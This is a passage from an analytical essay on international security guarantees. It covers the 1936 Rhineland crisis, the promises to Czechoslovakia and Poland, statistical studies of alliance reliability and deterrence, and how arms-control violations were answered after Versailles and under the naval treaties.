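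Britain had few troops to include in any plan, because its army was scattered across the empire. Stanley Baldwin, who was prime minister in both 1925 and 1936, later told his colleagues that the Locarno commitment had seemed safe because France was strong and Germany disarmed. In the earlier model's terms, Britain signed when *K*, the cost of acting, looked low, and German rearmament had raised it by 1936.

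No outside power gave a comparable guarantee of Germany's eastern frontiers. Germany was willing to accept its western borders but hoped to revise its border with Poland, and Britain did not want to fight over the eastern frontiers. Poland and Czechoslovakia signed arbitration treaties with Germany, and France separately promised to help them. The Polish and Czechoslovak foreign ministers could not attend the conference's plenary sessions until the day before it ended, according to *Locarno 1925*, a Foreign Office history.

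France's promises to its eastern allies depended on the Rhineland staying demilitarized. If Germany attacked Poland, the most direct help France could give was to invade Germany from the west, which would become much harder once Germany had troops and fortifications in the Rhineland.

### March 1936, day by day

Hitler's pretext for reoccupying the Rhineland was a treaty of mutual assistance that France and the Soviet Union had signed in May 1935. Germany claimed that it conflicted with Locarno. The other Locarno signatories rejected this argument that summer, according to the U.S. State Department's *Left bank of the Rhine*, and Hitler had publicly promised in May to observe Locarno as long as they did. The French Chamber of Deputies approved the Soviet treaty on 27 February 1936, but Hitler had already decided to act. Watt (1956), in *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland*, dates the decision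 to 12 February, on the evidence of Hitler's adjutant.

Pierre-Étienne Flandin, the French foreign minister, had expected since January that Germany would send troops into the Rhineland. His government had told the army to study possible responses, but France still had no plan when the troops arrived.

On Saturday 7 March, about 19 infantry battalions and 13 artillery battalions entered the zone, roughly 35,000 men including armed police. Only three battalions crossed to the west bank of the Rhine. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, German commanders kept their troops out of a strip about eight miles wide along the French and Belgian borders. Meanwhile, Germany declared in a memorandum that Locarno was no longer in force, and offered new non-aggression pacts, a new demilitarised zone on both sides of the border and a possible return to the League.

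The French cabinet met twice that day. Georges Mandel, a minister, demanded immediate mobilisation, but the military chiefs discouraged it. General Maurice Gamelin, the army chief, said he could call up the *couverture*, a partial mobilisation of about 750,000 men. The navy and air force said they could do nothing without a general mobilisation, which ministers thought would be an economic disaster. French intelligence had put German strength in the Rhineland at 265,000, counting members of Nazi party organisations as soldiers.

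On Sunday the French ministers decided to take the matter to the League. In London, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, wrote a memorandum for his colleagues, which *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence* quotes in part. Eden accepted that Hitler would repudiate any treaty once it became inconvenient and Germany was strong enough. He still wanted a settlement with Hitler, and wrote, "We must discourage any military action by France against Germany." In his view, the League's Council could find that Germany had broken the treaty, but only on the understanding that France would not then attack Germany and ask for British help.

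Eden told the Commons that there was no reason to think the German action implied "a threat of hostilities", the United Press Association's *Mr Eden Speaks* reported. He promised help if Germany attacked France or Belgium. The London newspapers unanimously opposed action.

In Paris on Tuesday, Flandin asked Britain, Belgium and Italy to support what amounted to an ultimatum demanding that Germany withdraw. Eden reported on the meeting the next day, and the UK Cabinet's *Conclusions of a Meeting of the Cabinet* (1936) records that the French proposed sanctions in stages, leading to military action by the Locarno powers if Germany refused to leave. The French and Belgians thought Germany would back down if the Locarno powers acted immediately. Otherwise, they expected a war within two or three years under much worse conditions, because they saw the Rhineland as the first of several small gains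 that Germany would take one at a time.

The cabinet instead agreed that Eden should privately ask Germany to withdraw all but a symbolic force and to build no fortifications while negotiations continued. The German ambassador refused on Thursday to discuss anything that limited German sovereignty in the Rhineland. Eden could get only an offer not to reinforce the garrisons if France and Belgium made a similar promise. That promise would have stopped France from assembling the troops it needed to force a withdrawal.

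Italy would not take on any obligations while under sanctions. Flandin suggested lifting them, but Eden did not encourage him. Belgium's prime minister, Paul van Zeeland, began seeking a compromise, which left France more isolated.

The League Council met in London on 14 March. On the 19th, twelve days after the troops moved in, it found unanimously that Germany had broken the Treaty of Versailles. Germany voted against the finding, but the Council did not count its vote, or those of France and Belgium. Germany therefore could not block the finding the way Japan had blocked a resolution over Manchuria.

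Germany's opponents then proposed that an international force occupy a strip along the border until they could negotiate a new settlement. Britain and Italy were to pledge support for "any measures which shall be jointly decided upon" if conciliation failed. This pledge was closer to the collective guarantee of Luxembourg than to Locarno's several guarantee. Germany rejected the proposals on 24 March. The Council postponed further action that day and kept doing so until it stopped meeting in 1939.

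British, French and Belgian officers held staff talks in mid-April. The British could promise only two divisions within fifteen days of the outbreak of war. A 1936 editorial republished by The Jerusalem Post quotes Eden's assurance that the talks would not prejudice a settlement. The talks were useful mainly because they let Britain plan openly with one side, which it had not been able to do since promising in 1925 to defend both.

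### Trigger, forces or will?

Doubt about whether the guarantee had been triggered explains the guarantors' delay better than their failure to act. The U.S. State Department points out that none of the four governments claimed the conditions for immediate help had been met. They never settled whether garrisons spread across several towns counted as an "assembly of armed forces". But British ministers still treated the treaty as binding. Eden wrote on 8 March that France could always hold Britain to its obligations. Three days later he warned the cabinet that Britain would be "in an impossible position" if it refused any French and Belgian request for military help.

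The Council's finding of 19 March removed much of the remaining doubt. Under the slower route in Article 4, a breach of the zone obliged each signatory to help, even if the breach was not an act of aggression. The treaty did not define that help, and a guarantor could have argued that diplomatic support was enough. But Flandin had asked the Council for the assistance Locarno promised, and Britain and Italy did nothing to make Germany leave.

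Britain was short of forces. The service ministers told the cabinet on 11 March that the navy, army, air force and home anti-aircraft defences were all at a disadvantage. But waiting was unlikely to help. Duff Cooper, the war minister, expected that in three years Germany would have 100 divisions and a powerful fleet, and that Britain would be no better off in comparison.

France had plenty of soldiers but no force designed for a quick, limited operation. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the French army at nearly 650,000 men, about 100,000 of them near the German frontier. Its commanders had planned since 1929 to defend the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along the border, and offered the cabinet a choice between a vast mobilisation and doing nothing. The inflated estimate of German strength made a smaller operation look reckless. The estimate had some basis, since Germany absorbed the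 armed police and other organisations into its army, bringing the total in the zone to about 100,000 within weeks.

The evidence of unwillingness is strongest for Britain. Eden decided to restrain France three days before the cabinet heard from the service ministers. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, told Flandin that the public would not support even economic sanctions, which needed few troops. Some ministers thought sanctions might work, because Germany's economics minister was known to fear a shortage of foreign currency. Others objected that the United States might not cooperate and that a blockade would be very difficult.

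Many British people saw nothing wrong with German soldiers being in Germany. Lord Lothian, a Liberal peer, said they were "only going into their own back garden". Baldwin feared that defeating Germany with Soviet help would probably turn it communist, and a guarantor has little reason to act if it expects even success to bring a result it doesn't want.

French ministers faced an election within weeks, and newspapers of both left and right opposed action. Officials also advised that a march into Germany needed the approval of the League or the guarantors, so that France would not look like the aggressor. The mutual guarantee therefore restrained France even while Germany was breaking it. But Watt thinks that taking the case to the League gave a divided cabinet a reason to postpone its decision, and that it would be an exaggeration to say the League thwarted a French will to act.

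These causes reinforced one another. Ministers might have been bolder with a stronger army, which they might have built if they had intended to use it. Unwillingness was probably the most important cause in Britain's case, because Britain also refused measures that needed little force and did not act after the Council had confirmed the breach. Italy, which did not act either, had a separate quarrel with the states asking for its help. France came closest to acting, and a Belgian general wrote in his diary that Belgium and Britain would have to follow if France acted.

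### Would German troops have withdrawn?

Many writers regard the Rhineland crisis as the last chance to stop Hitler with little loss. RealClearHistory's *Reflecting on the Rhineland Crisis* (2026) attributes a version of this view to Henry Kissinger, the historian and former American secretary of state. The National WWII Museum's *The Spirit of Locarno* asserts that France alone could have driven the German troops out.

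There is good evidence that France could have won a fight. The historian Parker (1956) judged in *The First Capitulation* that a large attack by the *couverture*, the French covering army, promised success. Germany had about 800,000 soldiers in the autumn of 1935, but many were undertrained and there were no trained reserves. France might also have had Polish and Czechoslovak help. General Alfred Jodl, a senior German staff officer, testified at his Nuremberg trial that "the French covering army alone could have blown us to pieces". He had a motive to say so, because he was arguing that such a small German force could not have had aggressive aims.

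It is less clear that the Germans would have left without fighting. Watt wrote that their troops were to withdraw if France acted. When German attachés in London reported during the talks there that war was about as likely as peace, the war minister, Werner von Blomberg, wanted to pull the garrisons out of Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken. This suggests that German commanders might have advised a retreat.

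Lemay (2006), in *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936*, calls the withdrawal order a legend. He argues that the German army was never instructed to evacuate the Rhineland if France reacted strongly, and that its leaders had wanted to reoccupy the zone since late 1933. The order of 2 March, as the U.S. Naval Institute describes it, told commanders who met opposition to take no counteraction without consulting their superiors, which is not an order to retreat. Hitler would then have had to decide, and when Blomberg lost his nerve, Hitler ignored him.

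Eden wrote in *The Eden Memoirs* that only France could have acted immediately and that fighting would probably have followed. He had his own record to defend, but his account fits the evidence at least as well as the view that Germany was certainly bluffing.

The French army was probably strong enough to remove the Germans, though it might have had to fight a war to do so. Even if the Germans had left without a fight, France would have had to either occupy the zone indefinitely or withdraw, after which Germany could try again. But Germany was far weaker in 1936 than in 1939, so the French and Belgian argument for early action did not depend on Hitler bluffing.

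### From the Rhineland to Prague and Warsaw

The reoccupation weakened guarantees elsewhere. Belgium declared a policy of neutrality in October 1936, and in April 1937 Britain and France released it from its Locarno obligations to them. Konstantin von Neurath, the German foreign minister, told an American diplomat that Germany would wait until it had fortified the Rhineland, and that the countries of central Europe would then see that France could not enter Germany at will.

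Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and then demanded the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. France had a treaty duty to defend Czechoslovakia but did not want to fight for it, especially without Britain. At Munich on 29–30 September, Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed that Czechoslovakia must give up the region, which contained most of its border fortifications.

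In return, Britain and France offered to guarantee what remained of Czechoslovakia against unprovoked aggression. Germany and Italy were to add their guarantees once Czechoslovakia had settled its disputes with Poland and Hungary. The British and French guarantee was to replace the country's existing military alliances, so Czechoslovakia was giving up defensible territory and an ally for a guarantee that still had to be negotiated.

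Sir Thomas Inskip, the British minister for defence coordination, told the Commons on 4 October that Britain felt a moral obligation to treat the guarantee as already in force. Privately, British ministers soon tried to limit it by suggesting that it should operate only if three of the four powers agreed to act. Under that rule, if Germany attacked, Britain and France would have needed the agreement of Italy, Germany's partner. In early 1939 Germany put off giving its own guarantee.

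Slovakia declared independence under German pressure on 14 March 1939, and German troops occupied Prague the next day. Neville Chamberlain, by then prime minister, told the Commons that the obligation no longer applied because internal disruption had ended the state whose frontiers Britain had proposed to guarantee. Germany had helped to cause that disruption, so on Chamberlain's reading an aggressor could cancel the guarantee by breaking up the guaranteed state before invading it.

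Germany's occupation of Prague in March 1939 changed British policy within weeks. On 31 March Chamberlain promised that Britain would give Poland all the support in its power if an action clearly threatened Polish independence and Poland considered it vital to resist with its forces. France took the same position. Britain had let Poland help decide when the guarantee applied, whereas the Locarno guarantors had judged for themselves what counted as an emergency.

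The promise still lacked a military plan that could save Poland. That spring, British and French staff officers concluded that they could do little to relieve Poland at the start of a war, so its fate would depend on the outcome of a long one. In May, Gamelin nevertheless promised the Poles that most of the French army would attack Germany from about the fifteenth day of mobilisation.

Britain signed a formal alliance with Poland on 25 August, two days after the German–Soviet non-aggression pact. Hitler had ordered an invasion for the next morning but postponed it when he heard of the alliance and learned that Italy was not ready for war. The guarantee may therefore have gained Poland a few days. He attacked on 1 September, apparently still hoping that Britain and France would stay out. On 22 August, according to notes of a speech to his commanders, he had called his enemies "little worms"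 whom he had seen at Munich. The Soviet pact had also made the attack much safer, so it is hard to say how much his contempt influenced his decision.

Britain and France declared war on 3 September. French troops advanced a few miles into the Saar region from 7 September, met little resistance and soon stopped. British aircraft attacked German warships, but over Germany they mostly dropped leaflets. On 17 September, about when the main French offensive was due, Soviet troops invaded Poland from the east. A secret protocol to Britain's alliance with Poland limited the promise of military help to an attack by Germany, so Britain had no duty to fight the Soviet Union.

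## How often are guarantees kept, and do they deter attack?

Britain and France declared war on Germany in September 1939, so most statistical studies would count their promises to Poland as kept, even though the two countries did little to save it. Political scientists have classified many such cases since 1980, and their estimates of how often allies keep their promises range from about a quarter to three-quarters, mainly because they count different things.

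### Counting kept promises

The earliest studies measured how often states joined their allies' wars. Alan Sabrosky's 1980 study, covering 1816 to 1965, found that they did so in 27% of cases, and another from the same year found 23%. Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gives both results. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Leeds, Long and Mitchell pointed out that many of these allies had never promised to fight in those wars. They checked what each treaty required and found that allies had honoured 74.5% of their commitments between 1816 and 1944.

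An invented example shows how coding can produce very different reliability rates from the same behaviour. Suppose that twenty states go to war and each has one ally. Five allies fight as promised, and three break a promise to fight. Four stay neutral, which is all they promised. The other eight have no duty to fight or stay neutral, because their treaties require only consultation or do not cover this enemy. A study that counts only the allies who fought as reliable gets 5 out of 20, or 25%. A study that leaves out the eight with no such duty and counts the four neutrals as faithful gets 9 out of 12, or 75%.

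Neither figure measures how likely a beneficiary is to get help. In the example, five of the eight allies that promised to fight did so (63%).

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found that states honoured only 50% of their commitments. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. States kept 78% of neutrality treaties and 74% of promises to join an offensive, but 41% of defence pacts and 37% of non-aggression pacts.

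Defence pacts are the closest of these to guarantees. Storm counts 59 times that a war tested a defence pact between 1816 and 1944, and 43 between 1945 and 2003. Allies kept 14% of the later promises, and Storm's figures imply that they kept about 61% of the earlier ones.

The newest estimate is higher. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) conclude that members fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over two hundred years. They too find that alliances were less reliable after the Second World War, particularly those with three or more members, but a few closely related cases account for the low figure among these larger alliances.

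Large alliances can also distort the totals. Suppose three victims of attack each have one ally, and all three allies fight. A fourth victim has nine allies under a single treaty, and none of them fight. A researcher who counts alliances would find that three of four were honored (75%), while one who counts allies would find that only three of twelve fought (25%).

### The American record since 1945

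According to Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States did not fulfil a single alliance commitment between 1945 and 2003. Storm tried to reconcile this record with the fact that most American alliances have lasted. Checking the obligations in each case left only five tests of American defence commitments. Two were crises over islands held by Taiwan, in 1954–55 and 1958, and one was the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. The other two came from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both, so it could not have fought for one without fighting against the other.

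In August 1958 mainland China began shelling Kinmen, a Taiwan-held island just off its coast. In a 1954 treaty, the United States had agreed to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". The treaty named Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, but not Kinmen. American warships escorted supply convoys most of the way to the island, and the United States gave Taiwan's air force new missiles. Kinmen held out, and the shelling eased in October. But the case counts as a broken promise in the data because the United States never joined the fighting.

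Storm would count arms, deployments and political support as help, and judge each promise by its own text and circumstances. Storm also objects to counting only wars between states, which leaves out NATO's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

These criticisms are fair, but under a looser test that counts any assistance, a guarantor could hardly ever default. The usual rule is at least definite, though its results can be misleading. Under it, Britain and France count as having kept their word to Poland, even though Poland lost all its territory, and the United States counts as having broken its word to Taiwan, which kept the island.

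### Which allies default

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) tried to explain why states broke about a quarter of the alliance commitments they made between 1816 and 1944. She reasoned that because alliances are burdensome, governments that form them usually mean to keep them. She therefore expected defaults when a state had little to lose by defaulting or when circumstances had changed since the alliance began. Her results fit this account. Allies were more likely to default after a change in the power of the states involved or in how they made policy, and non-democracies and major powers broke more promises than other states.

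Either kind of change can make a sincere promise no longer worth keeping, as in the earlier model. Johnson and Wolford (2022) note in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* that changes in military capability in either direction are among the best predictors of default. A state that has become stronger may need its ally less. The result for major powers is bad for small beneficiaries, because often only a major power is strong enough to protect them.

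Nieman and Gibler, writing on the website Political Violence at a Glance, dispute the result for democracies. Many democracies are in regions that have settled their territorial disputes, so their allies seldom call on them and they have few chances to break their commitments. After accounting for how dangerous a region is, Nieman and Gibler find that democracies are no more reliable than other states. They cite France, a democracy that abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938. Democracies may also look reliable because they tend to promise less, as Chiba and colleagues found in their work on treaty design.

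### The guarantees that nobody tests

All these rates come from guarantees that somebody challenged, which are probably weaker than the rest. Statisticians call this selection bias.

Suppose guarantors would keep 90% of 100 strong guarantees and 30% of 100 weak ones, an average of 60%. If rivals attack 10 states with strong guarantees and 40 with weak ones, guarantors will keep 9 of the strong guarantees and 12 of the weak ones. A researcher would then report a reliability of 42% (21 out of 50). If nuclear weapons later made the strong guarantees too dangerous to challenge, the reported rate would fall to 30%, even though no guarantor had become less likely to keep its promises.

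Something like this may have happened after 1945. By Storm's count, wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19% of those active from then to 2003. Applying the 61% rate to the tested alliances of the earlier period puts overall reliability between 32%, if every untested alliance would have failed, and 79%, if every untested one would have held. The same calculation for the later period gives a range of 3% to 84%. The calculation is rough because some alliances faced several tests, but it shows that the statistics cannot establish that guarantees in general became less reliable.

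A government that is already under attack can take little comfort from this, because its own guarantee is now one of the tested ones.

Johnson and Wolford provide direct evidence of selection. They find that unreliable alliances are especially likely to attract challenges, but disputes involving them are least likely to escalate. A state that doubts its ally tends to make concessions instead of risking war. Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938 without fighting, so France's failure to defend Czechoslovakia does not appear in a list of wars.

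Concessions of this kind can hide defaults. Suppose that 30 of the 40 states whose weak guarantees were challenged in the earlier example give in before a war starts. The other 10 fight, and their guarantors help 3 of them. Together with the 9 strong guarantees that held, that makes 12 promises kept in 20 wars, or 60%. This happens to match the true average, but it leaves out the 30 states that made concessions because nobody expected their guarantors to act.

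### Do alliances prevent attacks?

In most studies of deterrence, researchers record, for each pair of states in each year, whether one started a militarised dispute with the other, meaning that it threatened, displayed or used force. They then compare targets with and without allies, allowing for differences such as relative power. In a second 2003 article, which Benson reviews, Leeds found that between 1816 and 1944 states were less likely to start disputes with a target that had a defensive alliance. Disputes were more likely when the potential attacker had an offensive or neutrality pact. Such pacts can encourage an attacker by promising it help or by promising that another state will stay out.

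Johnson and Leeds (2011), in *Defense Pacts*, studied agreements from 1816 to 2001 and found that countries in defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. The second finding is evidence against the concern that a guarantee might encourage the protected state to pick quarrels.

Benson thought that the usual categories grouped very different promises together. For example, researchers had classed the Anglo-Polish alliance of August 1939 as purely defensive, though it allowed the allies to act before Germany attacked. He sorted 319 commitments made between 1816 and 2000 by their purpose and by the conditions under which an ally would intervene. A deterrent promise aims to stop an adversary from changing the existing situation, while a compellent one aims to force a change.

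| Type of promise | Number | When an ally must help | Relationship with conflict |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Conditional deterrent | 139 | After an adversary attacks | Outsiders 18% less likely to start a dispute with a member |
| Unconditional deterrent | 64 | Against a threat, even before an attack | No deterrent effect, and sometimes more violence |
| Probabilistic deterrent | 64 | After an attack, but with a way out | No deterrent effect |
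| Conditional compellent | 19 | If the adversary rejects a stated demand | None discernible |
| Unconditional compellent | 33 | In any war, whoever starts it | Members 249% more likely to start a dispute |

The 18% reduction is modest. If a state had a 0.5% chance each year of a dispute with a particular rival, the alliance would lower it to 0.41%, and the chance of at least one dispute over twenty years would fall from 9.5% to 7.9%. The benefit seems greater for the states that most need it, since Benson finds that minor powers with this kind of promise from a major power seldom suffer violent attacks.

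The results for the other deterrent promises need more caution. Governments may offer an unconditional promise only when war already looks likely, as Britain did with Poland. Such a promise can fail because it came too late, and it can also give the adversary a reason to strike first. Benson's example of a probabilistic promise is the American treaty with Taiwan, whose reference to constitutional processes left room for Congress to refuse. Governments may choose such wording when a commitment looks risky, so the poor results may be partly due to the situation rather than the wording.

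States whose alliances prepare more in peacetime are also attacked less often. Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) summarises a study by Johnson, Leeds and Wu of disputes from 1816 to 2000. A state whose alliance required a high level of military coordination was 23% less likely to become a target than one whose alliance required little. This gives some statistical support to Freedman's emphasis on NATO's peacetime preparations. The study also found that an ally's military strength matters more for deterrence when the two states' foreign policies differ, and that similar policies matter more when the ally is weak.

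Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, used a different comparison to challenge the idea that alliances deter attack. They divided the record into ten-year periods, noted whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared how much conflict it had before and after. They concluded that alliances do not prevent war and may provoke it. *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (Chicago Policy Review, 2015) concluded from their findings that governments should value alliances for other reasons, such as geostrategic advantage.

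Comparing a state before and after it gains an ally avoids some problems, because its geography and many of its old quarrels stay the same. But states often look for allies when danger is growing. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of a dispute over five years. Then a rival rearms, which would raise the chance to 30%, but an alliance keeps it to 20%. The comparison shows the risk doubling, although the alliance has cut it by a third.

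In *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson (2017) defended the case for deterrence, arguing that a credible alliance makes a challenger expect greater losses from using force and a lower chance of success. James Morrow then re-analysed the data from both sides of the debate in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* and argued that each side had included cases that could not settle the question. His results suggest that alliances deter when the opposing states have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only when they do not. A new alliance may alarm a state that had no quarrel with its members, but it mainly shows an established enemy that an attack would be harder.

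If Morrow is right, the evidence for deterrence is strongest where a guarantee responds to an existing conflict. The evidence still supports only a modest average effect. Governments don't form alliances at random, so even careful comparisons may not separate the effect of a promise from the reasons for making it.

### Guarantees of ceasefires

States that have just fought each other have the kind of history Morrow describes. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied ceasefires in wars between states after the Second World War. She estimated how the terms of each agreement affected the risk that fighting would resume, given how long peace had already lasted. She accounted for how decisively the war had ended, how costly it had been and how strong the two sides were.

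Fortna found that peace lasted longer after stronger ceasefire agreements. Explicit guarantees by third parties helped, as did demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes. Her controls weaken the objection that agreements merely reflect how much the parties already want peace, though they cannot capture everything the two governments knew about each other's intentions. Mediators may also work hardest on the ceasefires most likely to collapse, which would make agreements look less effective than they are.

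The peace between Egypt and Israel shows how hard it is to isolate a guarantee's effect. When the two countries signed their treaty in 1979, the United States promised Israel it would take remedial measures if Egypt broke the treaty. The treaty also limited the forces each side could keep near the border, observers monitored the Sinai, and both countries received large amounts of American aid. The peace has lasted, but any of these other arrangements might have been enough to keep it without the promise.

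### Does one broken promise weaken others?

Guarantors often say that they must act to protect their reputation. If they are wrong, they lose less by defaulting (*R* in the earlier model) than they claim.

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press found that leaders in the crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War judged an opponent's threats mainly by whether the opponent had the power to carry them out and enough at stake to want to. In 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. American and British officials still took him seriously when he renewed the threat in 1961.

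Hitler's "little worms" remark about Munich suggests that reputation sometimes matters. Press considers the remark unrepresentative because German leaders discussed the military balance far more than past British and French retreats. Even if he is right, breaking one guarantee can weaken later ones by changing that balance. After Munich, Britain and France could no longer count on Czechoslovakia's army and border defences, which made it harder to help Poland.

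States do seem to consider past broken commitments when choosing an ally. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (Narang and LeVeck, 2019) reviews several studies of this. Douglas Gibler found that states with a record of honouring their commitments were more likely to find new partners. Mark Crescenzi and his co-authors found that past violations affected later alliances, using a model that gave older violations less weight. Michaela Mattes found that partners of an unreliable state wrote more precise treaties and built closer military institutions.

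Yet unreliable states still find allies. Narang and LeVeck show that such states are more likely to enter alliances with several members, where one member's failure to help does less damage, and that states with an unreliable partner sign more alliances to protect themselves. Suppose one ally is 50% likely to help and three others are each 80% likely. If they decide independently and help from one is enough, the chance that none helps is 0.5 × 0.2³, or 0.4%. But each may become less willing to act because the others are there, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The tendency of unreliable states to join large alliances might also help explain why Chiba, Johnson and Leeds found large alliances less reliable after 1945.

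Other governments may also care why a state broke its promise. *Previous commitments & future promises* examined 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950. It suggests that states that broke their promises because of constraints beyond their control could still form alliances later.

Existing allies may even welcome a broken guarantee to another country. In *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, Henry (2022) used declassified documents to study five cases involving American alliances in Asia between 1949 and 1969. He argues that an ally which fears escalation more than abandonment will encourage the United States not to defend another country. During the crisis of 1954–55, for example, Australia and New Zealand worried about being drawn into a war with China over small islands held by Taiwan. American firmness could have reduced their confidence in Washington's judgement.

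The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* reports that core US allies have not hedged, even though talk of annexing Greenland and of bargains with Russia and China has added to their recent doubts about the United States. This shows that an alliance can survive a loss of trust, but it is weak evidence that the allies still expect the United States to fight for them, because they may have no better protector.

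## What happens after an arms-control violation is detected?

Violations of arms-control treaties are often harder to detect than the wars in the statistical studies of alliances, so negotiators have put much of their effort into inspections, satellites and other ways of catching cheats. In January 1961, when Americans were debating whether anyone could verify a ban on nuclear tests, Iklé (1961) asked in *After Detection—What?* what governments would do once they had caught a violator.

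### Iklé's argument

Iklé started from the premise that detection deters a state only if it fears the response. His RAND study considered military measures, world opinion, and the political reaction of the injured country. He saw reasons to doubt that governments would make any of these severe enough to deter violations.

He expected little from world opinion because, in a phrase that Roberts quotes, "memory is so short". Suppose, for example, that a violation brings a state 1 unit a year for twenty years, and sanctions take away 4 a year. The sanctions must last more than five years to outweigh the gain. If other governments lose interest and lift them after three, the violator comes out 8 units ahead.

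The injured government may have other business with the violator, such as a trade agreement or a larger treaty. Iklé predicted that it would not want to endanger more promising policies to punish something already done. He expected political and economic sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, though adventurous governments are probably more likely to cheat. He also doubted that such sanctions would work without military measures.

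An injured country that responds with military measures has to make what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and accepting a greater risk of an arms race. Governments often sign arms-control treaties to avoid both, so responding this way means giving up the benefits they signed for.

Voters will accept these sacrifices only if they believe the accusation, and Iklé wanted evidence that the public would regard as authoritative and impartial. Roberts describes a case that lacked such evidence, the Reagan administration's allegation in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its partners had used chemical and biological weapons, known as "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to convince many allies, who became less willing to trust later American evidence.

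### Germany after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 volunteers and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. From January 1920 an Allied commission under a French general, Charles Nollet, sent officers to inspect barracks and factories. The commission could only report breaches, but the Allied governments could punish them by occupying more German territory or delaying the withdrawal of their troops from the Rhineland.

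At first, the Allies successfully used the threat of occupation to enforce the Treaty of Versailles. At a conference in Spa in July 1920, they threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany cut its army to the treaty limit by the following January. Germany made the cuts, and the inspectors went on to supervise the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles.

German officers also hid weapons and obstructed visits, and inspections almost stopped when French troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923. In September 1924 the commission began a new general inspection. It found that the army was training extra short-term volunteers and had in effect kept its forbidden general staff, and that some arms factories had not converted to civilian work. The Allies therefore refused to leave the zone around Cologne, which they were due to evacuate on 10 January 1925.

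The penalty was easy to impose, since the troops only had to stay where they were. But within months Britain and France wanted the Locarno treaty and German membership in the League more than the remaining disarmament. They began withdrawing troops from Cologne in December 1925 with several demands still unmet, much as Iklé would have predicted. On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian revealed that the German army had been obtaining munitions from the Soviet Union. Nine days later the Allies agreed to withdraw the commission, and it left Germany on 31 January 1927. The League's Council could still order an investigation by majority vote, but it never did.

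This leniency was defensible at the time, because the breaches of the 1920s did not make Germany a match for France, and overlooking them seemed worthwhile in exchange for the Locarno treaties. But the Allies withdrew their inspectors and, in 1930, their remaining troops from the Rhineland before Germany became dangerous. When Hitler announced an air force and conscription in March 1935, the violation was obvious without inspectors, but the Allies no longer had an easy way to punish it.

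The League's Council condemned Germany in April. In June, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet up to 35% as large as the British fleet, including submarines. In return for this limit, Britain accepted Germany's breach of the earlier one. Nine months later, Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland.

### Japan and the Washington naval system

Each party to the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could respond to a violation by building more ships. The Washington treaty of February 1922 limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar vessels, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended limits to smaller warships. No inspectors checked compliance with either treaty, so navies relied on published figures, attachés and spies.

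Some cheating went unnoticed. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, but they were considerably heavier. Britain learned that the Italian cruiser Gorizia was over the limit only because it needed repairs at Gibraltar in August 1936, a few months before the naval treaties expired.

Japan challenged the Washington Naval Treaty mainly by legal means. Many of its naval officers resented a ratio that kept their fleet smaller than the American and British ones. The treaty allowed any party to end it with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. It walked out of a new naval conference in January 1936 after the other powers refused to let it have an equal fleet, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year.

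The United States and Britain could not treat this as a violation, so they had to decide whether to outbuild Japan. The American threat to do so was weak at first, because Congress had not funded all the ships the treaties permitted. In 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to the treaty limits, but not beyond them.

Secrecy then slowed the response. In February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan refused to answer. It had already begun building the Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. The three powers raised their limit to 45,000 tons that June. Congress approved a 20% increase in the US fleet in 1938 and one of about 70% in 1940.

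This was reciprocal enforcement on a huge scale. Japan could not match it in the long run, but large warships took years to build. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% in 1944, so the American programme gave Japan a reason to attack early. Benson and Smith found the same danger in new alliances that need time to prepare. Japan had other reasons for war, above all the American oil embargo, but the case shows a limit to Iklé's remedy, because a threat to rearm deters a state that can wait but may lead a state that thinks its chances are getting worse to attack sooner.

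### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. They killed more than 1,400 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), an Arabic newspaper. United Nations inspectors were already in the city, and within four weeks they confirmed that sarin had been used. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession, but it had accepted an older ban on use.

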